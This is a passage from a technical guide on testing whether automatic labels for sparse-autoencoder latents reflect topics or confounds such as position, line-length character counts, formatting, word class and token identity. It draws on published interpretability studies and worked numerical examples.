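$$\mathbf{h}_{c,t} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{pos}_t + \mathbf{ctx}_c + \mathbf{resid}_{c,t}$$

$\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all contexts and positions. $\mathbf{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, $\mathbf{ctx}_c$ is the average for context $c$ minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and $\mathbf{resid}_{c,t}$ is what remains. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) also averages over many samples to separate the part that depends on position from the part that depends on the text.

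Projection is linear, so projecting each part on $\mathbf{d}_i$ gives the same split for a single latent. Suppose the projection is 9 at the start and 1 at the end of an article about beekeeping, and 7 at the start and −1 at the end of an article about tax. The average is 4. Position moves the value up or down by 4 and the choice of article moves it by 1, so position accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. But the highest value is in the beekeeping article, and with more articles of both kinds, beekeeping articles could easily fill the top examples.

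A low share for position is not evidence for a topical label, because the latent might still depend on word class or on distance from a paragraph break, which comes at a different place in every text. To test for dependence on paragraph breaks, the checker has to recalculate the curve using distance from the break instead of position in the input.

The first token needs separate treatment because activations there can be huge. The GPT-2 latent for the first token typically has a value of about 14.7 on that token. If it also had a value of 1 on 30% of later tokens, regardless of position, position would account for about 94% of its variance in contexts of 64 tokens. With the first token excluded, position would account for none. The checker should calculate $R$ both with and without the first token. If the two results differ a lot, the whole rule may be that the latent fires on the first token.

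The $R$ that can arise by chance also depends on the amount of text. With $N$ contexts, a latent that doesn't depend on position can get an $R$ of up to about $1/N$, which is negligible for 5,000 contexts but 10% for ten. Ten contexts of 1,024 tokens contain less independent evidence than the token count suggests, because the signal along a latent's direction persists from one token to the next. One long passage with a high signal can produce a convincing bump in the curve.

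More text doesn't help if the texts all have the same structure. For example, if every context starts at the beginning of an article, the curve for a latent that responds to definitions will be high at the start. *Neurons in Large Language Models* guards against this by using encyclopedia articles, mathematics exercises and computer code, and treats an activation pattern as positional when it stays the same across these domains. Starting the contexts at random points in long documents also breaks the link between position and content.

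### The position score and layer 0

A simpler summary of the same curve, the position score, takes its highest point:

$$s_i = \max_t \bar{a}_i(t)$$

This score works best at the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small. A token's activations there are the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position, so one can construct every input by combining each token in the vocabulary with each position. The average at each position then covers all tokens equally, so no position is tied to particular subject matter.

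An autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on these inputs in contexts of 128 tokens, had only about 50 latents with a high position score. Their activation at a given position hardly depended on the token, so they were position latents. Latents for particular tokens and latents for positions were almost entirely separate.

Each of the first few positions had at least one latent of its own, and some had several. Later positions shared latents, each of which covered a range of positions. Before the ReLU step, a latent's value rose and fell along the 128-token input almost like a sine wave, but it went above zero only once. Some of these latents peak in the middle of a context, so a rank correlation on activations can miss them.

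The position score measures how high a latent's activation gets instead of how much it changes with position. A latent with an activation of 10 at every position scores 10 even though it doesn't depend on position, while a latent that fires at 3 only on tokens 40 to 60 scores 3. This hardly matters in layer 0, because the activation of a latent for one token averages out to almost nothing over the whole vocabulary. In later layers, any dense latent could get a high score. Attention also mixes information from earlier tokens into each position in those layers, so listing every possible input is no longer feasible, and token and position are unlikely to stay cleanly separated. Variance across positions is the better choice there.

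### Positions beyond the training length

The same layer-0 autoencoder failed on inputs longer than the 128 tokens it was trained on. Its reconstruction error became larger than that of a random vector of similar norm. Position latents fired at late positions as if those positions were much earlier. Latents for particular tokens also became noisy. For example, one for arrows such as "->" also fired on the word fragment "leep" late in the context.

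The autoencoder had never received the position vectors beyond 128 during training, so it had no latents to represent them and had not learned to stop them from interfering with its existing latents. The only connection between "leep" and the arrows is that the context was too long, but a reader who saw them together might look for a shared meaning.

How much this applies to other models depends on how they handle position. GPT-2 small learns a separate vector for each absolute position and adds it to the activations. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which add no position vector and affect only how attention compares tokens. Autoencoders for Pythia, a family of models with rotary embeddings, did not break down in the same way. But at least some of these autoencoders were trained on sequences of varying length, so rotary embeddings may not be the only reason.

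Llama-3.1-8B also has rotary embeddings. He and colleagues trained autoencoders for this model on 1,024-token sequences and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was only 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. These are averages over the whole dictionary, so a few position latents could behave strangely without visibly changing them.

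A model can represent position without position vectors. *Neurons in Large Language Models* describes a small model trained without any position encoding that still developed neurons that fired only before or after a certain position. Position latents can therefore appear in models with or without position vectors, but anyone who wants to know what a latent means should first test it within its training length.

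### Moving and editing the text

All the tests so far use ordinary text, in which position is correlated with other things, such as how much material the text has introduced. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that concepts can accumulate over a context until representing the activations takes more latents than the sparsity constraint allows. OpenAI's researchers found that later tokens in GPT-2 small were harder to reconstruct, and suspected that the activations there contained more features.

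How reconstruction error changes with position varies within a model. Lieberum and colleagues measured it in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. For the attention output, error rose with position but was nearly flat after 100 tokens. For the output of the MLP sublayer, it peaked at about the tenth token and then declined slightly. In either case, a latent that correlates with distance from the start of the text might be tracking something else that builds up over the same distance.

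Editing the text can distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how four pure types of latent should respond when only one thing in a passage changes.

| Change | Context-position latent | Paragraph latent | Sentence latent | Topical latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put 200 tokens of other text and a paragraph break before the passage | changes | same | same | same |
| Merge two paragraphs into one | same | changes | same | same |
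| Split a long sentence into two | same | same | changes | same |
| Replace the subject but keep the lengths and punctuation | same | same | same | changes |

The first change is the easiest to make, and Neuronpedia's live testing is enough for it. If the label "names of people and places" were correct, the invented latent would fire on the opening of a biography wherever it appears in the input. The latent does fire when the biography comes first. But when 200 tokens of other text precede the biography, the latent fires on the first 20 tokens of that text, even if they contain no names, and not on the biography, so these two inputs are enough to reject the label.

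A latent that depends on position might fire on the first 20 tokens of a document or on the first 20 tokens of the input. These two rules make the same predictions if every input is a single document shown from its beginning. To tell them apart, you can test the latent on an input that starts in the middle of a document, or on one where a second document begins halfway through.

A thorough version places each of several passages at several positions, for example after 0, 100, 500 and 900 tokens of other text. The split into position, context and remainder applies directly to the resulting grid of passages and positions. Because every passage appears at every position, this design removes the link between position and subject matter found in ordinary documents.

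The added text can itself confound the test. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries have a latent, active on about 20% of tokens, whose strongest activations are mostly on repetitive text such as series of dates or chapter numbers. Repeating one neutral sentence 20 times could therefore activate a latent that has nothing to do with position. Adding an unrelated article avoids the repetition but introduces new concepts. Comparing information-rich and nearly empty additions of the same length shows whether the latent tracks position or the amount of information. The whole input should also fit within the context length used to train the autoencoder, and the comparison should exclude the first token, since a passage moved away from the start no longer contains it.

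Sun and colleagues used an edit of this kind on latent 8680 in layer 5, a paragraph latent they had found by its correlation with distance from the last newline. They added newlines that changed the formatting without starting a new paragraph. The latent did not respond to these newlines and still marked where the real paragraphs began. They concluded that the direction tracks true paragraph breaks, for which distance from the last newline had only been a proxy.

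The edit rules out the simplest explanation, that the latent fires soon after a newline. It also distinguishes this latent from one that counts the characters in a line, which should respond to every newline. But it doesn't show how the model recognizes a real paragraph break. The model might use the full stop before the newline or the change of subject after it. If it mainly uses the change of subject, the latent depends partly on meaning, and it would be wrong to call it a low-level signal. Removing the real breaks without changing the words would help to decide, because a latent that still marks where each paragraph used to begin must be using the content.

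The result also matters for automatic grading of explanations. For this latent, "beginnings of paragraphs" is closer to the truth than the newline rule. But a grader that used the newline rule as its answer key would mark that explanation wrong on exactly the texts where it made the better prediction.

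## A worked case of latents that count characters in a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed width, with breaks wherever the limit falls in the sentence. A model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks too, and some latents fire at a certain number of characters after the last break, almost regardless of the text's topic. These latents make a good worked case because researchers have traced them from the model's task to individual latents and then to their published labels. The evidence for the task and the latents is much better than the evidence about the labels.

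### Why a line break requires a character count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In one prompt, the lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line is 42 characters long, which leaves eight. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space before it, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits.

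A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a sequence of integers, one per token. Counting tokens isn't enough to determine the remaining room, because some tokens have many more characters than others.

The model also has to infer the line width, which isn't given in the prompt. The first line of the prompt has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the width is between 49 and 52. The model then has to compare the current count with the width, and the remaining room with the length of a word it hasn't produced yet.

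### A family of latents for the count

To find latents that count characters in a line, Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. The new breaks are unrelated to the content, so words of all kinds appear at any given distance from a break. A latent that still fires mainly at one distance is unlikely to be responding to subject matter.

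The researchers averaged each latent's activation at every character count to get its tuning curve. The latents came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, with a dictionary of 10 million latents. Ten of them had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each was active over one range of counts, the ranges overlapped, and those further along the line were wider. Two of these latents were active on the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, one with a range of about 35 to 55 characters and the other about 45 to 65. The ranges are approximate, since "called" ends at character 42, which is outside the second range.

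At most character counts, about two of the ten latents are active, so their average density in wrapped text is around 20%, above the usual 10% cutoff for a dense latent. But in a 600-character paragraph without line breaks, a latent that fires only between 35 and 55 characters would be active on about 3% of the tokens. A search for dense latents could therefore find this latent in wrapped text such as old emails but miss it in ordinary web text.

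The ten latents are pieces of a single structure. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found the directions in which these 150 vectors varied most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. Within those six dimensions, the vectors form a long twisted curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. They call the curve a manifold, meaning here that the count alone determines a point's position on it. The latents' decoder directions are spaced along the curve, and mixtures of two or three neighbouring latents closely reproduce the points in between.

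A curve that bends through a few dimensions lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line, the model would need very large activations at one end, and giving each count its own dimension would use far too many dimensions.

Even a perfect label for one latent therefore describes only part of the curve. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the latents on such a curve to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. An explainer works on one latent at a time, so it doesn't compare latents with ranges of 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, although the comparison would strongly suggest that they belong together.

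### How the model arrives at the count

The model builds the count with attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Gurnee and colleagues found that several first-layer heads attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over the most recent tokens. Each head's output is a rough estimate of the count, based on an average token length of about four characters.

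For example, a head might attend to the line break for four tokens and then be able to spread its attention over at most eight. While it attends to the break, it contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. When it no longer attends to the break at all, the line must have at least 12 tokens, so the head contributes an estimate of about 48 characters. The head also adjusts its estimate up if the tokens it attends to are longer than average, and down if they are shorter.

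No single head gives a precise count, but their sum is fairly accurate. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variance in the count ($R^2$ = 0.93), and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the activations after layer 1 were still typically off by about five characters. So a rule such as "fires between 35 and 55 characters" will make mistakes near both ends of the range even if it describes the latent correctly.

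### Comparing the count with the line width

The activations at each line break contain a second count, the length of the line that has just ended. This count has its own latents and curve. The model has to compare the two curves to determine whether the current line is nearly full.

Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. After the rotation, each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A head attends most strongly where the two line up, so it attends to the last line break when the count is just below the width. This works for any line width because the rotation shifts the whole curve.

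A single boundary head cannot tell 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. The model gets a good estimate of the remaining space by combining several heads with different shifts. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word. The model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary separated positions with a line break from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.91.

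These steps involve latents that would be hard to tell apart by their top examples, because all of them would show many words near the ends of lines. One kind fires when the end of the line is near, regardless of the next word. Another fires only if the next word is too long to fit, and a third only if the next word just fits.

### Changing the count inside the model

Tuning curves show only correlation, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the count. They removed the directions of the count curve from the activations at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

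In a second experiment, they changed the count itself. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's activation at the last word, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{42}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}$ are averages over all tokens with those counts. They made a matching change at the previous word to keep the two counts consistent, and did this at three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They could also change this by editing the estimate of the remaining characters.

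This is good evidence that Haiku uses the count to place line breaks, but weaker evidence about any one latent, because both experiments changed the whole curve at once. A latent with a range of 35 to 55 characters might also serve another purpose unrelated to line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that directions which carry one signal can also carry others, though they think this is less likely here because the count is active on so many tokens.

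The researchers also used what they had learned to mislead the model. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", a marker in code diffs after which a count might sensibly start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the model became less likely to predict the line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of those with a large effect were related to code or were delimiters.

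The experiment measured attention and predictions, so it doesn't directly show how the latents behave. But if the count is wrong, latents that depend on it should also fire in the wrong places. "Characters since the last line break" is then a good rule for prose but a less reliable one for code, and anyone who uses it as ground truth should account for that when choosing test texts.

### The same signal in open models

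Haiku's weights and this crosscoder are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can look up the labels of its latents. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights, some of which have public dictionaries. They took 1,000 documents without line breaks from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, wrapped them at 150 characters, and recorded each token's distance from the last break.

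The table shows how often each model put a line break in the right place. It also shows results for linear probes, simple formulas that predict the character count from the activations. Each model had a probe trained at every layer, and the table gives the layer where the probe did best and its $R^2$ there. For Gemma 3 and GPT-2, the line-break accuracy is the range over several model sizes.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Correct line breaks |
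|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | not given |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 63.9–75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7% |

GPT-2 is poor at this task at every size. Even its largest version gets only 19.7% of the line breaks right, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky think the difference comes mainly from the training data and how much formatted text it contained. A search of GPT-2's dictionaries may therefore find few good character-count latents, even though much of the older work on automated labels used that model.

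A higher probe $R^2$ doesn't always go with more accurate line-break prediction. Pythia 160M has a slightly higher $R^2$ than Pythia 410M but gets far fewer breaks right, so its activations seem to contain a count that the model uses badly. Gemma 3 4B has a low $R^2$, though the models in its family predict line breaks well. A linear probe reads the count along a single direction, which may work poorly if the count lies on a strongly bent curve. So a low $R^2$ is weak evidence that a model has no character-count latents.

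The best layer in all seven models also comes after the first two, whereas Haiku's count was already very accurate by then. Someone looking for such latents should search every layer instead of relying on the one that worked best in another model.

### From the tuning curve to the label

At the best layer of each model with a public dictionary, Sinii and Balagansky ranked the latents by how much their average activation varied with the character count. Latent 126269, from the larger Llama Scope dictionary for layer 5, ranked fourth for Llama 3.1 8B, and its tuning curve peaks near character 62. Gemma Scope latent 44341, from layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, ranked fifth and peaks near character 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents in each model cover almost the whole line. For Llama and Gemma, the selected latents together closely reproduce the curve of average activations, much as the ten latents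 did in Haiku.

The curves are based on at least 10,000 lines, from 1,000 documents of ten or more lines each, so chance is unlikely to produce a clear peak. Content is also unlikely to produce one in the middle of a line, because the line breaks are artificial. It could have an effect at the start of a line, though. Long words are more likely to run over the limit, so they begin lines more often, and a latent that responds to long words could appear to track the start of the line. This may partly explain why the GPT-2 latents vary mostly near the edges of the line, as Sinii and Balagansky note, but it doesn't explain a peak at 62 or 69.

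If all the lines have the same width, the curve alone also can't show whether a latent tracks the distance from the last break or the distance to the next one. In lines of 150 characters, for example, the 62nd character is always about 88 characters from the limit. This ambiguity matters most for latents that peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues avoided it by using many widths, and they found latents that would be easy to misdescribe from a single width. Three of them were active at about 20 to 45 characters, but one fired at all line widths, another fired more on long lines, and the third fired more when the limit was near.

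Sinii and Balagansky then compared the tuning curves with the automatic labels and concluded that the labels often sound plausible but miss the latents' role in tracking position. An interactive figure puts each latent's Neuronpedia page next to its curve. However, they don't count the mislabelled latents, so they give no error rate. They also don't quote the labels in their text or say whether the wrong ones named topics, and a label such as "punctuation" would be wrong without being topical. Their conclusion makes wrong labels on such latents believable, but it is the judgement of two people who looked at a few dozen latents at most.

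Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble early in their project, when they saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely connected with line breaks but couldn't tell from the activating examples how they differed. The latents' roles became clear only on the artificially wrapped text. One family, for example, tracks how many characters were still free when a line ended. The next word was probably too long to fit in that space, so the count helps to predict it. The researchers remark that one might be tempted to dismiss these as mere "newline" latents. Someone reading only the top examples could settle on that vague label or on a false topical one.

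### What an explainer would see

Neuronpedia has labels for some latents in the same Llama Scope dictionary but not others. GPT-4o-mini labelled latent 126579 "names referenced in the text". That latent's page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from SlimPajama, a large collection consisting mostly of web text. Latent 126153 has no explanation. Neither latent shows any sign of counting characters, but any label for a character-count latent in this dictionary would be based on the same kind of text.

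Suppose a latent fires only around character 62 of a line. At roughly 4.5 characters per token, that is about the 14th token after a line break. Most prose on the web has line breaks only between paragraphs, so the latent would fire once in each paragraph, usually in the opening sentence, and never in a short heading or list item. A prompt of 128 tokens has fewer than 600 characters, so the latent may fire only once or twice in it.

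The explainer would then receive marked words from the opening sentences of paragraphs, and nothing in them would suggest counting characters. If the latent activates slightly more strongly on some kind of word, that kind could fill the top examples, as names did for the invented latent.

The label and the tuning curve may also both be right, since the curve comes from artificially wrapped text and the label from ordinary web pages. A latent could respond to names on web pages and also track position in wrapped text. An average activation of 0.3 at character 62 might mean a value of 0.3 on every token there, or a value of 3 on one token in ten. In the second case, something besides the count must determine which tokens activate the latent, and an accurate label would have to mention it. Sinii and Balagansky describe many labels as only partially aligned with the curves, which is consistent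 with such mixed latents.

### Rewrapping the text

Moving the line breaks while keeping the words the same is a simple way to test whether a latent tracks character count or topic. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate their line wrapping with the opening sentence of the Gettysburg Address at a width of 40 characters. The table shows where an ideal latent that fires between 20 and 30 characters into a line would be active with the text wrapped at 40 characters, wrapped at 30, and without line breaks. It treats every word as one token and omits punctuation.

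| Line width | Words on which the latent fires |
|---|---|
| 40 | seven, years, ago, forth, on, this, conceived, in, proposition, equal |
| 30 | seven, years, ago, forth, on, new, nation, Liberty, and, proposition, created |
| No breaks | seven, years, ago |

An explainer shown only the marked words "nation", "Liberty" and "created" could easily write the label "founding ideals of the United States". If that label were right, the latent would fire on "nation" and "Liberty" at every width. The character-count latent fires on them only at a width of 30, and in the unbroken version it stops firing after "ago", which comes before all three words.

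A mixed latent might fire on "Liberty" in all three versions but more strongly at a width of 30, or only when the word is political and also falls within the range. Testing several widths also helps separate latents that count characters since the last break from those that count characters left before the next one. The test text needs at least a few lines before the part being tested, because Haiku predicted breaks reliably only from about the third line.

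A label based on a tuning curve can also be wrong. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, used tuning curves to find Gemma Scope latents for other ordered quantities, including the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of code and the row of a table. Four latents in Gemma 2 2B ranked among the top 20 for more than one of these quantities. Someone who had looked at only one quantity might have called one of them a bracket-depth or table-row latent. But all four fired mainly when the value was zero, and Bassi and Tomar conclude that they are better described as detecting the beginning of a structure. A latent that peaks just after a line break may be doing the same, so a checker should test whether it also fires at the start of a table or code block before calling it a character-count latent.

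## Testing for formatting, word class, token identity and token frequency

A latent that responds to bullet points, nouns or a particular word is easy to mistake for a topical latent, because a text's topic affects both its layout and its vocabulary. Recipes contain ingredient lists, and articles about beekeeping contain the word "hive". Testing for these signals usually requires editing text to change the signal while keeping the topic the same, or the reverse.

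### Formatting and whitespace

A formatting latent responds to cues such as indentation, list marks, capital letters or punctuation placement. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) describe several that they found by reading examples from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. One fires on the colon in a time of day such as "7:30", one on a comma inside parentheses, and one on amounts of money written with a currency sign. An explainer could easily label the first "event schedules" and the third "household finances".

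A small edit can be enough to test the colon latent. "John 3:16" also has a colon after a number no higher than 12, but it has nothing to do with schedules. If the latent fires there too, the form of the text explains its activation better than the topic does.

A fuller test, the format swap, changes the format while keeping the words, then does the reverse. The table gives invented average activations for a latent labelled "cooking instructions".

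| | Recipe | Tax guide |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 6 | 5.5 |
| Plain prose | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding bullets raises the latent's activation by 5 for either topic, while switching from tax to cooking raises it by only 0.5. The top examples could still all be bulleted recipes, because that 0.5 determines the ranking among lists. If the latent instead had an activation of 6 on the bulleted recipe and 0 on the unbulleted recipe and both tax texts, it would depend on the combination of bullets and cooking, and neither "lists" nor "cooking" would be an adequate label.

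*SteerRM* (2026) applies the first half of this test to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It compares answers that have the same content with and without Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. For each pair, it averages every latent's activation over the tokens of each version and takes the difference, then selects latents whose activation rises strongly and consistently with Markdown. The method finds formatting latents without relying on labels. But it doesn't hold the format fixed and vary the content, so it can also select latents that respond to Markdown only in answers about certain subjects.

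Averaging over a whole answer also favours latents that are active on many tokens. In a 200-token answer, a latent with a value of 10 on two asterisks and 0 elsewhere averages 0.1, while one with a value of 1 on every token averages 1. A better way to check a single latent is to compare its values on the words that appear in both versions. If they rise when the words are in a list, the latent responds to being inside a list. If only the asterisks activate it, it responds to that particular token.

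*SteerRM* leaves out special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, so it doesn't test latents that respond to the markers around each turn in a chat. Users ask many questions, so a latent that fires throughout a user's turn could get a label such as "requests for health advice". To check, one can put the same passage in a user's turn, in a chatbot's turn and in a plain document. The markers also push the passage further from the start of the input, so the plain document needs an equal number of neutral tokens before the passage. A dictionary trained only on ordinary documents may react unpredictably to chat markers, in which case the test is weak evidence about the label.

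Format swaps have other weaknesses. Changing the format often changes the tokens. For example, "honey" might be one token and "HONEY" three, so a latent for the word "honey" could look like a latent for lower-case text. Indentation also moves words further along the line, which can affect character-count latents. Formatting added only for the test may also lack its usual function, so a latent that ignores it may still track the structure it normally marks. The paragraph latent, for example, ignored extra newlines but still tracked real paragraph breaks.

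*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) sorts latents with less effort by using a language model to decide from their explanations which are related to formatting. The prompt's definition of formatting includes punctuation, capitals, whitespace, list markers and text length. This is practical for thousands of latents, but it tests only the explanations. A character-count latent explained as "founding ideals of the United States" would be misclassified as unrelated to formatting. If explainers mistake formatting for topics more often than the reverse, the method will undercount formatting latents.

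### Word class

Some latents fire on content words, such as nouns and verbs, but not on function words, such as "the" and "of". Content words also reveal a text's topic. If several top examples come from texts about medicine, the marked words will be words like "patient", "dose" and "treated", and "medical treatment" will seem like an obvious label.

Sun and colleagues looked for these latents in Gemma 2 2B using 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English text with a word-class tag on every word. They merged similar tags and measured how well each class predicted whether a dense latent was active. No single class worked well enough, so they combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a group they call "meaningful words". This group predicted many dense latents in the early layers with an AUROC of about 0.8. Nouns and proper nouns together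 were also good predictors. Verbs alone and function words, such as articles and prepositions, were worse predictors.

Latent 15089 in layer 2 fires on words with a lot of meaning. Its antipodal partner, latent 13092, fires on proper nouns and function words, a mixture that no ordinary word class covers. Latent 7507 in layer 3 fires selectively on proper nouns.

Both the prediction and the outcome are yes-or-no values here, so the AUROC has a simple form:

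$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{meaningful} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{not meaningful} \mid \text{inactive})\big]$$

This is the balanced accuracy of guessing that the latent is active on exactly the meaningful words. It can be close to 0.8 even when the latent is inactive on most meaningful words. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words, and a latent fires on 30% of them and on nothing else. Then 100% of the active tokens are meaningful words and 59% of the inactive tokens are not, so the AUROC is 0.79. The word class doesn't explain why the latent doesn't fire on the other 70% of meaningful words, but a topic could.

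The problem is worse for rare latents. A latent that really tracks beekeeping and fires on 1% of tokens, all of them nouns such as "hive", would get an AUROC of 0.75, the cutoff that Sun and colleagues used for dense latents. Anyone who applies their test to an ordinary latent should also calculate the share of meaningful words on which it fires. That share is only 2% for the beekeeping latent, so "meaningful words" is the wrong explanation.

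Swapping words for others of the same class gives more direct evidence. For example, changing "The keeper lifts the frame from the hive" to "The auditor lifts the form from the desk" changes the topic but keeps the word classes. A word-class latent should respond to both sentences in the same way, while a beekeeping latent should respond only to the first.

Words that change class between sentences help to separate word class from token identity. "Can" is a noun in "a can of paint" and a function word in "we can paint", so a latent that tracks nouns in context should fire only on the first. But many word-class latents occur in early layers, where the model has had little chance to use the context. A latent there might fire on both uses because it responds to a long list of words that includes "can". It would then be closer to a token-identity latent, although its AUROC for word class could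 still be good.

Sun and colleagues also chose their combined group after the separate classes had predicted poorly, so the group may fit these sentences slightly better than new ones. With about 200,000 tokens, this effect is probably small. A larger concern is that meaningful words are rarer and usually longer than function words, so a latent that tracks frequency or length could be mistaken for a word-class latent.

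### Token identity

A token-identity latent responds to a particular token or a small set of tokens, whatever the surrounding text is about. One test is to give the model a single token, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker. If "hive" alone activates the latent as strongly as any passage about bees, the latent doesn't need the surrounding text to activate that strongly.

Dooms and Wilhelm ran this test on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35–45% of its latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Among the first 21 latents in layer 8, they found one for the word "told", one for "recipe" and "recipes", and one for "weeks", "months" and "years". A reader who saw only top examples might label the "recipe" latent "cooking", though the word alone may be enough to activate it.

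Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much context the context-dependent latents need. They took each latent's strongest example and found the shortest stretch of text, ending at the active token, that restored 90% of the activation. Many latents needed only one or two tokens. This measurement is a useful test of a topical label because a topic usually takes more than two words to establish. A minority of the layer 8 latents didn't respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and those latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

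Position latents can pass the single-token test because the token comes right after the start of the input. In this test, the invented latent that fires on the first 20 tokens would fire on every token in the vocabulary. A token-identity latent should fire on only a few, so the checker needs to test many tokens, not just the suspected one.

These results come from an old, small model, and two words are often enough to identify a topic. "Bee" is strongly associated with beekeeping, so a beekeeping latent might well fire on that word alone. The checker also has to test the word with another meaning, as in "spelling bee". If the latent fires equally strongly, it is responding to the word rather than the topic.

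### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test for latents that seemed to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such latents by comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text and keeping the latents whose activations differ most. But the two kinds of text also differ in wording, since step-by-step reasoning contains many phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down".

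Their main experiments covered seven layers in three models, with two collections of reasoning text for each, making 14 configurations. Each test had four steps:

1. They recorded each latent's highest activation in 64-token chunks of reasoning text and of ordinary text from the Pile. They kept the 100 latents with the largest standardized difference between the two.
2. For each latent, they found the tokens, pairs and triples with the highest average activation in the reasoning text.
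3. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text. In some versions they placed three tokens at the front, spread them through the text or used them to replace random words. In others they inserted pairs, triples or tokens with some of their usual context.
4. They compared the latent's highest activation in the same text before and after the insertion.

They measured the change with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

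$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If the average rises from 1 to 3 and the standard deviation is 2, then $d = 1$. Ma and colleagues called a latent token-driven if $d$ reached 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 and weakly token-driven from 0.2, provided the change was statistically significant. They called the rest context-dependent. They classified each latent using the insertion method that had the strongest effect on it.

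Between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven, and 23% to 66% were in the strongest class. Further tests with Gemma 2 models gave somewhat lower results. In one case, 43% were at least weakly token-driven and 1% were in the strongest class. The problem is therefore common, but its frequency varies a lot between models and dictionaries.

A large $d$ also doesn't mean that the inserted tokens activated the latent as strongly as reasoning text does. Suppose a latent barely activates in ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and reaches 10 in reasoning text. If the inserted tokens raise its activation by 0.5, then $d = 1$, which counts as strongly token-driven. A checker should therefore report both $d$ and the activation after insertion as a share of the latent's usual maximum.

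The insertion test shows only that certain tokens are enough to raise the activation. Testing whether the latent also responds to reasoning without them requires the opposite edit, which removes the tokens but keeps the meaning. Ma and colleagues made such edits only for the context-dependent latents. For each one, they used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what the latent detected and then write two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that raised the activation above half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a top-activating reasoning example that kept the meaning but lowered the activation below 5% of that maximum.

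Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 latents tested in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on openings such as "I need to figure out" or on formal phrasing such as "We are given".

This is good evidence against labels such as "reasoning" for these latents, but the standard is strict, because a persistent search may find a few exceptions even for a latent that usually follows the labelled concept. Gemini 3 Pro also made the final classification. A test of a topical label would be more informative if it used a fixed number of texts written beforehand and reported how often the latent fires on each kind.

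### How much of the activation comes from a few tokens

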